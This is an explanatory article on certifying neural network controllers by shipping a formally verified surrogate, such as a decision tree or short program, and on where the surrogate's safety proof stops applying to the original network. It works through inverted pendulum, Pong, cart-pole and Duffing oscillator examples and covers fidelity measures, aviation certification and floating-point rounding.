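# Deploying a verified surrogate in place of a neural network controller as a certification strategy

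## What does it mean to ship the surrogate and discard the network?

A controller decides at regular intervals what a machine does next, such as how far to move a rudder, how much current to send to a motor, or whether to tell a pilot to climb. Engineers now often train neural networks as controllers because a network can learn behaviour that nobody knows how to write down as rules. But a trained network is a very large collection of numbers, and it is hard to prove that it will never steer the machine into danger. Some engineers therefore train a much simpler controller, called a surrogate, to imitate the network, and then prove that the surrogate is safe. The surrogate may be a decision tree, a table or a short program.

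Shipping the surrogate means the product runs a copy of the neural network, and the network itself is used only during development, to train the copy. The main alternative is to ship the network with a proved backup controller that can take over. The choice depends on what each proof covers, how much performance the copy loses, what the certification authority expects, and how complex a machine each method can handle.

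### Policies and the closed loop

A control policy is a function from the state of a system to an action. The state is the set of numbers that describe the system at one moment, such as position, speed and angle. A neural policy is a control policy in the form of a trained network. Most neural policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over a run. Training makes bad actions rarer in the situations encountered during those runs, but it doesn't rule them out, and the runs are always finite.

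Once installed, the policy reads the physical system's state and picks an action, the action changes the state, and the policy reads the new state. Safety is a property of this whole closed loop, because whether an action is safe depends on the state in which it is taken. For example, a hard left turn that is harmless in open water can make a ship hit a nearby pier.

Most tools for verifying neural networks check only whether the outputs stay within a specified range for a given range of inputs. In *Vancomycert*, a study of a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out that such tools consider the network alone, without the system's dynamics or the passage of time. Closed-loop verifiers include both by computing the set of states the system could occupy after each step. The exact sets are too complicated to handle, so the verifier encloses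 each one in a somewhat larger, simpler shape and starts the next step from that shape. The excess compounds with each step. Eventually the enclosure may overlap the unsafe region even though the real system never goes near it, and the verifier then can't establish whether the system is safe.

According to *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023), networks that choose from a few actions are especially hard to analyze because they tend to amplify these errors. A slightly inflated set can cross the boundary between "left" and "right", and the analysis must then follow both actions.

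The tools have improved a good deal, but Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability the central obstacle. They ran their verifier, CLIPPER, on 12 standard benchmark problems. The specification holds in eight of these, and CLIPPER certified six of the eight, over horizons of 20 to 50 time steps. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools they compared it with could settle the problem of a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

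### What a proof contains: the inverted pendulum

An inverted pendulum is a rod that stands on a pivot and falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses it as a running example, and it is simple enough that every part of a safety proof can be shown. Its state consists of the angle η from upright and the angular velocity ω. The action a is a push.

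A proof cannot include the physical rod, so it uses an environment model, which is the set of equations or transition rules that describe how the system responds. Here the model is a differential equation for the rate of change of η and ω under a given push. The researchers turn this equation into a rule for one time step, in which the new state is the old state plus the rate of change multiplied by the length of the step.

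The safety property is a precise statement that the system never enters a listed set of unsafe states. The pendulum starts with η and ω both between −20° and 20°, and it is unsafe as soon as either reaches −90° or 90°. Simulation cannot establish the property because there are infinitely many starting states and no limit on the number of steps.

What can establish it is an inductive invariant, a set of states that meets three conditions:

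- it contains every starting state;
- it contains no unsafe state;
- from any state inside it, one step of the controlled system leads to another state inside it.

If such a set exists, the system starts inside it and never leaves, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The check covers only a single step, but the conclusion holds for any number of steps. The whole permitted region usually can't serve as this set because it fails the third condition. For example, a rod at 89° that is swinging outward is still in the permitted region but is about to leave it. A working invariant is therefore smaller than the permitted region, often much smaller.

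Zhu and colleagues look for the invariant in the form of a polynomial E, known as a barrier certificate. E must be positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and must never increase when the system takes a step. The states where E is zero or negative then form the invariant. The controller enters this calculation only through the last requirement, but there it matters a great deal. The surrogate for the pendulum is one line long:

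a = −12.05η − 5.87ω

Substituting that line into the step rule gives a short formula, so a standard solver can search for the coefficients of E. If a neural network were used instead, the formula would have to include every neuron. Zhu and colleagues found the best network verifiers of the time ineffective for a neural controller with complex dynamics and no time limit.

### Distillation

The two coefficients in that line came from distillation, which means training the surrogate on the actions that the network chooses. The details differ between methods, but the usual steps are these:

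1. Train the network until it performs well.
2. Run it in the simulator and record each state together with the action that the network chose there.
3. Fit a tree or program to these pairs, so that it returns the same actions as often, or as nearly, as possible.
4. Run the surrogate itself, note the states that it reaches, look up what the network would do in them, add the new pairs to the data and fit again.

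The fourth step is needed because an imperfect copy gets into situations that the network avoids. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a half-finished steering program that drives a simulated car into a wall. The network never does this, so recordings of its driving don't show what to do next to a wall, which the program needs to learn. Fidelity is the degree to which the finished surrogate's actions match the network's.

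A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no comparisons ("is the ball more than three units to the left?") that ends in an action. In its simplest form, it divides the space of states into boxes and assigns one action to each box. If the environment model is also made of linear pieces, a fixed number of steps of the tree and environment running together can be written as a collection of linear inequalities, which solvers handle routinely.

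*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compares verification times for a decision tree and a neural network on the video game Pong. The researchers computed how far a given game state can shift before the controller changes its action. For a tree with 769 nodes, this took under three seconds at each of five states. For a network trained on the same game, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

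### Four things one might ship

With a network and a surrogate both in hand, an engineer has four options.

- Option A, ship the surrogate alone: the tree or program runs in the product, and the proof covers that same tree or program in closed loop with the environment model.
- Option B, ship the network with a verified fallback: the network runs under a monitor that can hand control to a proved controller, and the proof covers the fallback and the rule for handing over.
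- Option C, ship the network and cite the surrogate's proof: the network runs on its own, and the proof covers a copy that is not in the product.
- Option D, verify the network itself: the network runs on its own, and the proof covers the network in closed loop with the environment model.

In option B, the monitor is the code that decides at each step whether the network's action is allowed, and the monitor and the fallback together form a shield. This design still uses the surrogate, but to guard the network rather than replace it.

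Option C appears to offer the benefits of option A while keeping the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) comes close to this approach. Farooq and Iqbal distilled the networks that steer a team of simulated drones into decision trees that chose the same action 97.9% of the time, then analysed a probabilistic model built from the trees. For five drones, the model gave a collision probability of 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. Simulations with the original networks gave 0.2%. That agreement is encouraging, but the evidence about the networks comes from testing, since the formal analysis covers the trees. For deployment, Farooq and Iqbal recommend adding runtime monitoring, which moves towards option B.

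Option D is feasible when the problem has a simple enough structure. In the vancomycin study, the danger is a drug concentration above a toxic limit. Sirman and colleagues showed that it is enough to check one condition on a single dose: the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose will add must not exceed the limit. An automatic verifier checks this condition on the network. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then confirms that the condition keeps the patient below the limit through any number of doses. The concentrations below the limit are in effect the inductive invariant, and no surrogate is needed. The method relies on a deliberately simple model of the body and a condition that is linear in the network's one output, neither of which is available for a quadrotor.

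The distinction between A and C disappears if the surrogate behaves exactly like the network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* gives a procedure for converting a network with a fixed set of actions into a decision tree with identical behaviour, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network. Ordinary distillation produces an approximation, and everything that follows concerns approximations unless it mentions exact conversion.

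### Certification and the deployed artifact

The developer of a hobby robot can choose among the four options by personal preference, but for an aircraft somebody else has to agree to the choice. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes safety certification as assuring society that putting a system into use does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. Certification essentially means scrutinizing an argument in which the applicant makes claims about safety and must justify them with evidence.

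The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants the approval in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grants it in the European Union. A new type of aircraft needs a type certificate before it may enter service. In the process that EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes, the agency and the manufacturer first agree on which requirements apply and how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets them. The manufacturer then demonstrates compliance through analysis, simulation, and ground and flight tests, and the agency issues the certificate if it is satisfied. Each authority also validates the other's certificates.

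Rushby explains that the authorities approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. The safety analysis works down from the aircraft through its systems to components that only have to meet their requirements. For software, the industry guidelines then focus on whether the executable code is correct. The amount of evidence required depends on the assurance level, which rises with the harm a failure could do. The current guidelines are DO-178C, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises them as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show compliance. The source code is part of the product's approved design, except at the lowest level for which DO-178C sets objectives. A manufacturer that modifies approved software has to analyse the effect of the change and repeat any verification the analysis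 shows is needed.

All of this applies to the deployed artifact, the software that runs in the product. Under option A, the proof matches the deployed artifact, at least down to the translation of the tree into machine code. Under option B, the evidence has to cover a network, a monitor and a fallback. Under option C, the manufacturer would present a proof about software that the product does not run.

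### Where the idea came from

Options A and B appeared about a year apart. In 2018 Verma and colleagues proposed writing policies in a small programming language and finding good programs by imitating a network. One of their programs controls the acceleration of a simulated racing car. It uses one of two formulas for the engine speed, depending on whether the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track. It reads two of the 29 available sensors. The programs replaced the network as the policy. They drove less well than the network, but a person could read them and a solver could check them. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) continues this work with simple programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the policies they copy.

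Bastani and colleagues likewise presented the tree as the policy to use. When they tried to prove that a tree for a simplified Pong never loses, the solver found a case in which the paddle oscillates near the edge of the screen and can miss the ball. They repaired the tree and completed the proof. They remark in a footnote that the network the tree was copied from did not have this fault, but they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

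Zhu and colleagues kept the network, reasoning that a controller too simple to perform well may still be able to keep a system safe. They cited experiments in which a robot under a simple linear policy could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently. Such a program would replace the network poorly but might still guard it well. They said the network needed a guard because a safety proof for the program "does not automatically lift" to the network, which may do things the program does not capture.

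## Why does the safety proof cover the surrogate and not the network?

A safety proof for a surrogate P shows that the environment model never reaches an unsafe state when P chooses the actions. If an engineer replaces P with the network N, some actions change, and so do the states that follow. The proof doesn't apply to N because the environment model and N form a different closed loop.

Only one condition of the inductive invariant involves the controller, namely that a step of the controlled system never leads out of the set. Zhu and colleagues checked this condition using the surrogate's formula. The network produces different next states, so the condition must be checked again for the network. They therefore warn that the proof does not automatically carry over to it.

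The surrogate's safety comes from the procedure that builds it, not from the network. Zhu and colleagues search for the program closest to the network among those they can prove safe, and penalise any candidate that enters an unsafe state. When a proof fails, their algorithm shrinks the region of starting states and searches for a new program there. Bastani and colleagues likewise repaired their Pong tree before they could complete its proof. Because such procedures keep working on the surrogate until the proof succeeds, they can produce a safe surrogate from an unsafe network.

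### A network that matches the surrogate on 99.95% of states

A system whose state is a single number x is enough to show this. x can start anywhere from −1 to 1, and the system is unsafe once x leaves that interval. At each step the controller chooses a number u, and the new state is x′ = x + u.

The surrogate P sets u = −0.5x. The new state is then 0.5x, so every step halves the distance to zero. The interval from −1 to 1 is an inductive invariant, and P is safe for any number of steps.

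The network N outputs the same u as P except when x is between 0.900 and 0.901, where it outputs u = +0.2. This makes x′ about 1.1, which is unsafe. The band is 0.001 wide in an interval of width 2, so N and P have the same output on 99.95% of states.

Suppose an engineer tests N from 1,000 starting states chosen uniformly at random. Each start has a 0.9995 chance of missing the band, so the chance that they all miss it is 0.9995^1,000, or about 61%. Longer runs don't help, because a run that starts outside the band has x between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and never reaches 0.9 after that. The engineer would need about 6,000 starts for a 95% chance of finding the fault. Faults can be much harder to find when there are more state variables. With two variables, a fault that takes up the same share of each variable's range fills one four-millionth of the states, and 1,000 random starts miss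 it more than 99.9% of the time.

The example is artificial. A network with a continuous output can climb steeply over a very short distance, but it can't jump from −0.45 to +0.2. A network that picks from a list of actions does jump at every boundary between actions. Failures of this general kind also happen in practice. Zhu and colleagues proved a surrogate safe for a pendulum under tighter limits than the original network was trained for. When the network ran under the same limits without its shield, it became unsafe in 41 of 1,000 simulated runs.

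### Fidelity, reward and readability

The usual measures of how well a surrogate copies a network don't establish whether it is reasonable to ship the network and cite the surrogate's proof (Option C). A second network, M, shows why. M sets u = −0.4x, so the new state is 0.6x and M is safe. The table compares N and M with P. A run scores one point for each step that ends inside the interval. It lasts 100 steps but stops if x leaves the interval, so a run that starts in N's faulty band scores 0.

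| Measure | N (unsafe) | M (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| States where the action equals P's | 99.95% | only x = 0 |
| Average difference from P's action | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| Largest difference from P's action | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| Average test score (P scores 100) | 99.95 | 100 |

N matches P far better than M does by either of the first two measures, yet N is the unsafe one. In an average, good agreement in most states offsets a large error in a few, but a single bad state is enough to violate a safety property.

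Measuring fidelity along simulated runs can make the problem worse. Zhu and colleagues compare the program and network in the states the program visits, which is sensible for training because those states affect performance most. But in a run of 100 states under P, only the first can lie in the band, so N's measured agreement with P rises to 99.9995%. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) say that finding good measures of how well a distilled model approximates its network is an open problem.

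Real surrogates often disagree with their networks more than P does with N. Farooq and Iqbal's trees differed from the drones' networks 2.1% of the time, which is 42 times the share of states on which N and P disagree. Most of those disagreements may be harmless, as M's are, but nobody can tell from the percentage alone.

Test reward has the same weakness. N's average score is only 0.05 points below P's, and N would average a perfect 100 in 61% of tests with 1,000 random starts. After 1,000 clean runs, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of starts lead to failure. That may be good enough for some products, but it is a test result about the network, and the engineer could have obtained it without building a surrogate.

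A readable explanation doesn't help either. "Push back by half the distance from zero" is easy to understand and correctly describes N in 99.95% of states. But an inspector who approves that rule has approved only P, because the band where N behaves differently can't be inferred from the rule.

### Bounding the difference at every state

The proof also covers the network only if someone establishes a limit on the difference between the two controllers' actions at every state, and proves that the surrogate stays safe when any difference up to that limit is added to its action. P stays safe with any difference up to 0.5, because the new state is then at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from zero. Its proof therefore extends to M but not to N.

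Such a limit is hard to get for a large network. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, tried to verify networks that control a pendulum, a cart and a car from camera-like images. They distilled each network into small networks that read the position and speed directly, then computed which states the system could reach with the small networks in control. They say the results don't apply directly to the original network, and that finding the true largest difference between the original and the small networks is impractical because it means searching the space of all images.

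Researchers therefore estimate the difference between the network and the surrogate statistically. One method runs both controllers from the same random starting states and records the largest gap between their paths in each run. It then sorts these gaps and uses one near the top as the bound, which for 95% confidence with 1,000 runs is the 951st smallest. The researchers then enlarge the surrogate's set of reachable states by that amount.

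Applied to N and P, the method would almost certainly give a bound of zero, since their paths differ in only about one run in 2,000. The guarantee would be true, because at least 95% of random starts give identical paths, but N would still be unsafe. A statistical bound is evidence about the network, but it allows exceptions that a safety property rules out.

Converting the network exactly into a tree avoids the difficulty because the two behave identically, so an engineer can verify the tree and run the network. In Chang and colleagues' tests on two standard control problems, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on one problem and up to 2 times faster on the other.

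### The parallel argument in interpretable machine learning

Researchers in interpretable machine learning have had a similar dispute about explanations, which are often simpler models that imitate a black box (a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against relying on such explanations when the stakes are high. An explanation can't be completely faithful to the original, because it would then equal the original and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who doesn't know when it is wrong can't trust either model.

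Rudin adds that two models whose outputs closely match may calculate them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could imitate COMPAS fairly well by using race even if COMPAS never does.

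Rudin proposes using a simple model from the start. Three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests in data from Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

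Under option C, the manufacturer deploys the network controller but relies on a safety proof for the surrogate. If the surrogate performs as well as the network, the manufacturer can deploy the surrogate instead. If it performs worse, the two must act differently in some states. The manufacturer keeps the network because of those differences, but the surrogate's proof doesn't cover them.

The argument doesn't show that a good surrogate always exists. Rudin's claim that simple models usually match complex ones is mainly about data with a few meaningful variables, such as medical or criminal records, and may not carry over to control. Rudin also doesn't recommend distillation. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, explains that the builder of an interpretable model chooses from the many models that fit the data about equally well, rather than approximating a known black box. An engineer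 who followed this advice strictly would train the tree on the control task itself.

### Replies from those who defend surrogate explanations

Defenders of surrogate explanations think these explanations are useful despite being imperfect. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares them to idealised models in science. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas molecules never interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better. Similarly, a simple model can show which inputs affected a black box's output. One such model showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. Fleisher accepts that a simple model with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary, and that current explanation methods often give conflicting explanations.

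In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends small decision trees and rule lists in particular, arguing that their value lies in what they enable people to do with the original model. For instance, a tree copied from a diabetes predictor can show patients which changes in their habits would lower their predicted risk. Páez also points out that many different simple models can imitate the same black box equally well. This is harmless if the aim is a rough understanding, but it complicates option C, because two trees could be equally faithful to the same network and only one of them provably safe.

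There is some evidence that post-hoc explanations help in practice. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which radiologists used an AI system to find lung lesions in X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it, because they were better at judging when to overrule it. A controller that acts many times a second usually has no such expert checking each decision. *SIDEs* (2024) takes a middle position, arguing that a distorted explanation can be a legitimate idealisation but that several leading methods don't yet qualify.

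These replies are about understanding, which comes in degrees and is possible despite some errors. They support using a surrogate to study a network, for example to find suspicious situations that engineers can then test on the network itself. They don't justify option C, because a safety property is a claim about every state. The comparison with the gas law also breaks down. Physicists know under what conditions the gas law stops being accurate, but after ordinary distillation nobody has a complete list of the states where the copy and the network differ. Engineers would fix any difference they knew about, such as the band at 0.900.

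The reply closest to the logic of the proof is in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024). Oh argues that an interpretable model is itself only an approximation of the world, so it seems inconsistent to accept that approximation but reject a simple model's approximation of a black box. Oh is writing about scientific discovery, not reinforcement learning, but the same objection can be made to safety proofs. If a proof can use an environment model in place of the physical system, the objection would go, it should also be able to use a surrogate in place of the network.

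Engineers have to approximate the environment because they can't put a physical aircraft into a proof, and the possible error remains whichever controller they ship. The controller, however, is software that the manufacturer chooses. Installing P removes the mismatch between the controller in the proof and the one in the product.

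## What is proved about a surrogate, and what does the proof leave out?

Even when a manufacturer ships the surrogate, the proof treats it as a mathematical function acting on equations, while the product runs machine code that reads sensors and moves a physical machine. The proof's value depends on how much those differences matter. VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' method for training decision trees, and the program search of Zhu and colleagues show what researchers have proved and what they had to assume.

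### How VIPER trains a tree

VIPER uses the usual distillation loop, which ran for 80 iterations of ten games each on Atari Pong. Its new idea is that some states matter more than others. In Pong, one wrong move loses the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle, but the paddle has time to recover from a wrong move made while the ball is far away.

VIPER measures this difference with estimates of future reward. V(s) is the total reward expected from state s if the network stays in control. Q(s, a) is the reward expected if the controller first takes action a and the network then takes over. The weight of a state is the cost of the worst possible mistake there:

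weight(s) = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a)

Suppose the network would earn an average of 20 more points from a certain state, and the worst action there would still leave 19. The state's weight is the difference, 1. If another state is also worth 20 points but the worst action would leave none, its weight is 20, and VIPER samples it 20 times as often as the first when fitting the tree.

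Bastani and colleagues prove that without such weights, a copy that matches the original policy in more states can perform worse as a controller. Their example is a row of states with one reward at the right-hand end and a slightly larger one just below a state near the left-hand end. A policy that always moves left matches the best policy in all states except one, but it collects no reward because it fails to move down in that state. A policy that always moves right differs from the best policy in almost every state but collects nearly the full reward.

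Weighting also keeps trees small. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong, while the same training loop without weights needed 7,967. But the weights come from the reward, not the safety property. If the reward barely penalises some danger, the states around it get little weight, so good training doesn't replace the proof.

### The proofs for Pong and cart-pole

The 769-node tree has no safety proof. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the Atari game, so they could check only how far a state can shift before the tree changes its action. To prove that a tree never loses, they wrote a simpler game with known rules.

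In this toy Pong, a ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The state is five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. The ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed between 1 and 2 units per step. The player never loses if the ball always gets back to the upper half, because each return counts as a new start. Even the slowest ball can travel down the screen and up again in 40 steps, so the proof only has to cover 40 steps.

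Both the game and the tree divide the states into regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. The researchers wrote out these rules once for each of the 40 steps. They then used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, to search for a starting state from which the ball fails to come back.

The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in testing, but Z3 found the losing start near the edge of the screen. The researchers examined this case by hand and found two fixes. One was to add a comparison at the top of the tree that makes it pick a safer action in the region where it had chosen badly. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the game but not the tree. With either fix, Z3 confirmed that no losing start remains. Each check took under five seconds.

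This proof is about as strong as such proofs get, because it has no time limit and the environment is itself a program, so the model of it is exact. The cart-pole proofs are weaker. A cart-pole is a cart with a pole hinged on top. Its state consists of the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller pushes the cart with one of two fixed forces. A tree with a single comparison and two actions was enough to move the cart to the right without dropping the pole.

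The safety property is that the pole never leans beyond a set angle. Z3 proved it in 1.5 seconds, after two simplifications. First, the proof covers only ten steps, which is a fifth of a second if each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, as in the usual version of this benchmark. Second, it replaces the true equations with linear ones, which are accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. The proof does not bound the error this introduces. Bastani and colleagues suggest removing the first simplification by finding an invariant and the second by enclosing the true equations between linear bounds.

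They also proved stability, meaning that the system settles at its goal. This proof has no time limit and uses a more accurate model, a fifth-degree Taylor polynomial. It took 3.9 seconds and covers at least every starting state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. The analysis uses only the formula that the tree applies near the upright position, so it holds as long as the system stays where the tree applies that formula. Neither the neural network nor the tree distilled from it was stable, because a controller can earn full reward by keeping the pole up without ever settling. The researchers therefore distilled the tree used in this proof from a conventional controller, which they calculated from the system's equations, rather than from a neural network.

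### Searching for a program and its invariant together

VIPER trains a tree first and tries to prove it safe afterwards. Zhu and colleagues make the proof part of the search:

1. Pick a starting state that no proved formula covers yet.
2. Search for a linear formula that stays close to the network on runs from a region around that state. The first region includes every starting state.
3. Ask a solver for an invariant. If it finds none, halve the width of the region and go back to step 2.
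4. If it finds one, add the formula and its invariant to the program as a new branch. Stop when the invariants together cover every starting state.

Step 3 can fail even when the formula is safe, because the solver searches only for polynomials up to a degree that the user sets, and a suitable invariant may need a higher one. For the pendulum, it found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. The loop may also go on halving forever, although it finished on all 15 main benchmark problems with polynomials up to degree 4.

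One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Here x is the weight's position, y is its velocity and a is the controller's push:

- rate of change of x = y
- rate of change of y = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The weight starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. It is unsafe if either goes beyond −5 or 5. The first formula that the loop found was a = 0.39x − 1.41y. The solver could prove it safe only from some of the starts, namely those where the polynomial E₁ is zero or negative:

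E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

At the start x = 2.249, y = 2, E₁ is about 1,129, so the first proof doesn't cover it. The loop took this state as its next starting point and found a second formula, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, with its own polynomial:

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

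The finished program has three branches:

- if E₁ ≤ 0, use a = 0.39x − 1.41y;
- otherwise, if E₂ ≤ 0, use a = 0.88x − 2.34y;
- otherwise, abort.

The proof has to establish the three conditions for an invariant. E₁ or E₂ must be zero or negative at every starting state, both must be positive at every unsafe state, and neither polynomial may increase during a step that uses its corresponding formula. The start that caused the trouble illustrates the last condition. E₂ is about −164 there, so the program uses the second formula and gets a = −2.70. After one step of 0.01 seconds, the length used in the experiments, x is 2.269, y is 1.825 and E₂ has fallen to about −181, so the weight is deeper in the safe set. If it later enters the region where E₁ ≤ 0, the program switches to the first formula, which keeps it there.

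The program therefore never reaches its last branch within the model. An unexpected knock to a physical oscillator could trigger that branch, which specifies no action. A manufacturer that ships the program alone has to decide what the machine does in that case, and the proof doesn't cover that decision.

### What the proofs assume about the physical system

| Proof | Environment model | Time covered | Starting states |
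|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | exact rules of the game | unlimited | ball in the upper half, vertical speed from 1 to 2 |
| Cart-pole, safety | linear approximation | 10 steps | all four variables within 0.05 of zero |
| Cart-pole, stability | fifth-degree polynomial | unlimited | at least all states within 0.03 of zero |
| Duffing oscillator | differential equation in fixed time steps | unlimited | x within 2.5 of zero, y within 2 |

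All four also assume that the controller reads the true state without delay and that its action has exactly the modelled effect.

Zhu and colleagues compute each new state in their model by Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant for the whole step. They acknowledge that this can be a poor approximation when the equations are strongly nonlinear. The safety property applies only at the end of each step. They can add a disturbance to the equations, such as the curvature of a road, and the proof then holds for every disturbance up to a stated limit. They propose to estimate this limit by fitting a normal distribution to observations. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so any limit taken from it leaves some chance of a larger disturbance.

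Errors in the model can affect safety. For example, with the surrogate u = −0.5x, the one-variable system x′ = x + u stays in its safe interval, from −1 to 1, as long as the total error in each step is at most 0.5.

- Sensor error: if the sensor reads x + e instead of x, the action changes by 0.5e. An error of 0.6 in the reading therefore uses up 0.3 of the allowance and leaves 0.2 for everything else.
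- Mass: if the machine is lighter than the model, each push moves it further. When a push moves it k times as far as expected, the new state is (1 − 0.5k)x. The system stays safe up to k = 4, and beyond that each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.
- Delay: suppose the controller acts on readings that are three steps old, and the system has been resting at x = 1. The next states are 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 and −1.25. The controller keeps correcting for a position that the system has already left, and the fifth step is unsafe.

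The term −0.6y represents friction in the Duffing oscillator. The second formula adds −2.34y, so without friction the oscillator would keep about four-fifths of its damping. It would probably still be safe, but the solver checked the third condition with friction included, so someone would have to check it again without it.

An allowance of half the safe interval is also generous. The conditions on E₁ and E₂ require only that neither polynomial increases, so a formula can satisfy them with no margin.

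When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, its network failed in 77 of 1,000 simulated runs, and when they made it 15 cm longer, the network failed in 76. They treated each change as a new problem and searched for a new program and a new invariant, which took eight to ten minutes. This helps only if somebody knows that the pendulum has changed. An engineer who expects the mass to vary can instead require the invariant to hold for a range of masses, but this makes the solver's problem harder and may shrink the safe region it finds.

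### From exact numbers to computer arithmetic

The proof itself can also have a gap, because some of the solvers behind it round numbers. Z3 handles the linear conditions for Pong with exact fractions. The polynomial invariants and the cart-pole stability proof come from sum-of-squares solvers, which show that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. These solvers usually work with rounded numbers and stop when the remaining error is small. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) points out that a small error is not a guarantee. An engineer can convert the solver's answer to exact fractions and adjust it until the squares add up exactly to the polynomial, or prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control* (2026) recommends keeping the numerical solver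 and adding a certificate whenever somebody has to trust the result.

The margin for error can be small. In the published Duffing program, E₁ is −1.2 and E₂ is about 213 at the starting corner x = −2.5, y = −2, so only the first branch covers that corner. If a programmer rounded the first coefficient of E₁ from 20.9 to 21, E₁ would rise to 2.7 there, and the program would abort on a starting point that the proof covers.

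The same issue comes up when the surrogate runs. Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps about 7 decimal digits in single precision and about 16 in double precision. Suppose a tree goes left when x ≤ 1.00000001, and x is 1.00000002. In double precision the tree correctly goes right, but in single precision both numbers round to 1, so the tree goes left.

A small rounding error has a small effect on a function without jumps, but a tree's output can jump when the error moves an input across a threshold. The documentation for ONNX, a file format for moving trained models between programs, includes an example designed to show this problem. In *Issues when switching to float*, converting a tree that predicts a number to single precision changes its predictions by up to 191. The largest difference falls to 0.00002 when the steps before the tree run in double precision.

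Near many thresholds both actions are safe, so taking the wrong branch is harmless, but near others it can be dangerous. The original proof doesn't show where both actions are safe, because it checks only one action on each side of a threshold. An engineer can fix this by treating each threshold as a narrow band, slightly wider than the largest rounding error, and requiring the solver to show that both actions are safe inside it.

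Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz (2020), in *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code*, offer another solution. One of their examples, from NASA software that helps drones avoid other aircraft, computes how long two aircraft will take to reach the same altitude and returns zero if they are moving apart vertically. Rounding can make the program choose the wrong case and return zero when the true answer is positive. Their tool replaces the comparison with two stricter ones that allow for the rounding error. If neither holds, the program issues a warning and stops. A machine-checked proof confirms that when there is no warning, the program takes the same path as it would with exact arithmetic. A controller that must act at every step still needs an action to take when the warning occurs.

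For surrogates that consist of formulas, the usual approach is to calculate the largest possible rounding error and include it in the proof. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) does this for conventional controllers. It first proves the invariant in exact arithmetic, then shows that the rounded state also satisfies it.

### How the same gap affects networks

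These difficulties are far worse for a neural network that runs without a fallback. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the problem the implementation gap. Most verifiers analyse a copy of the network in ONNX format, with exact numbers. The result may not hold for the software that runs, though researchers usually assume it does. Floating-point addition can give different answers in different orders, and the order can change with the processor, the software library, or from one run to the next when the hardware does many additions at once.

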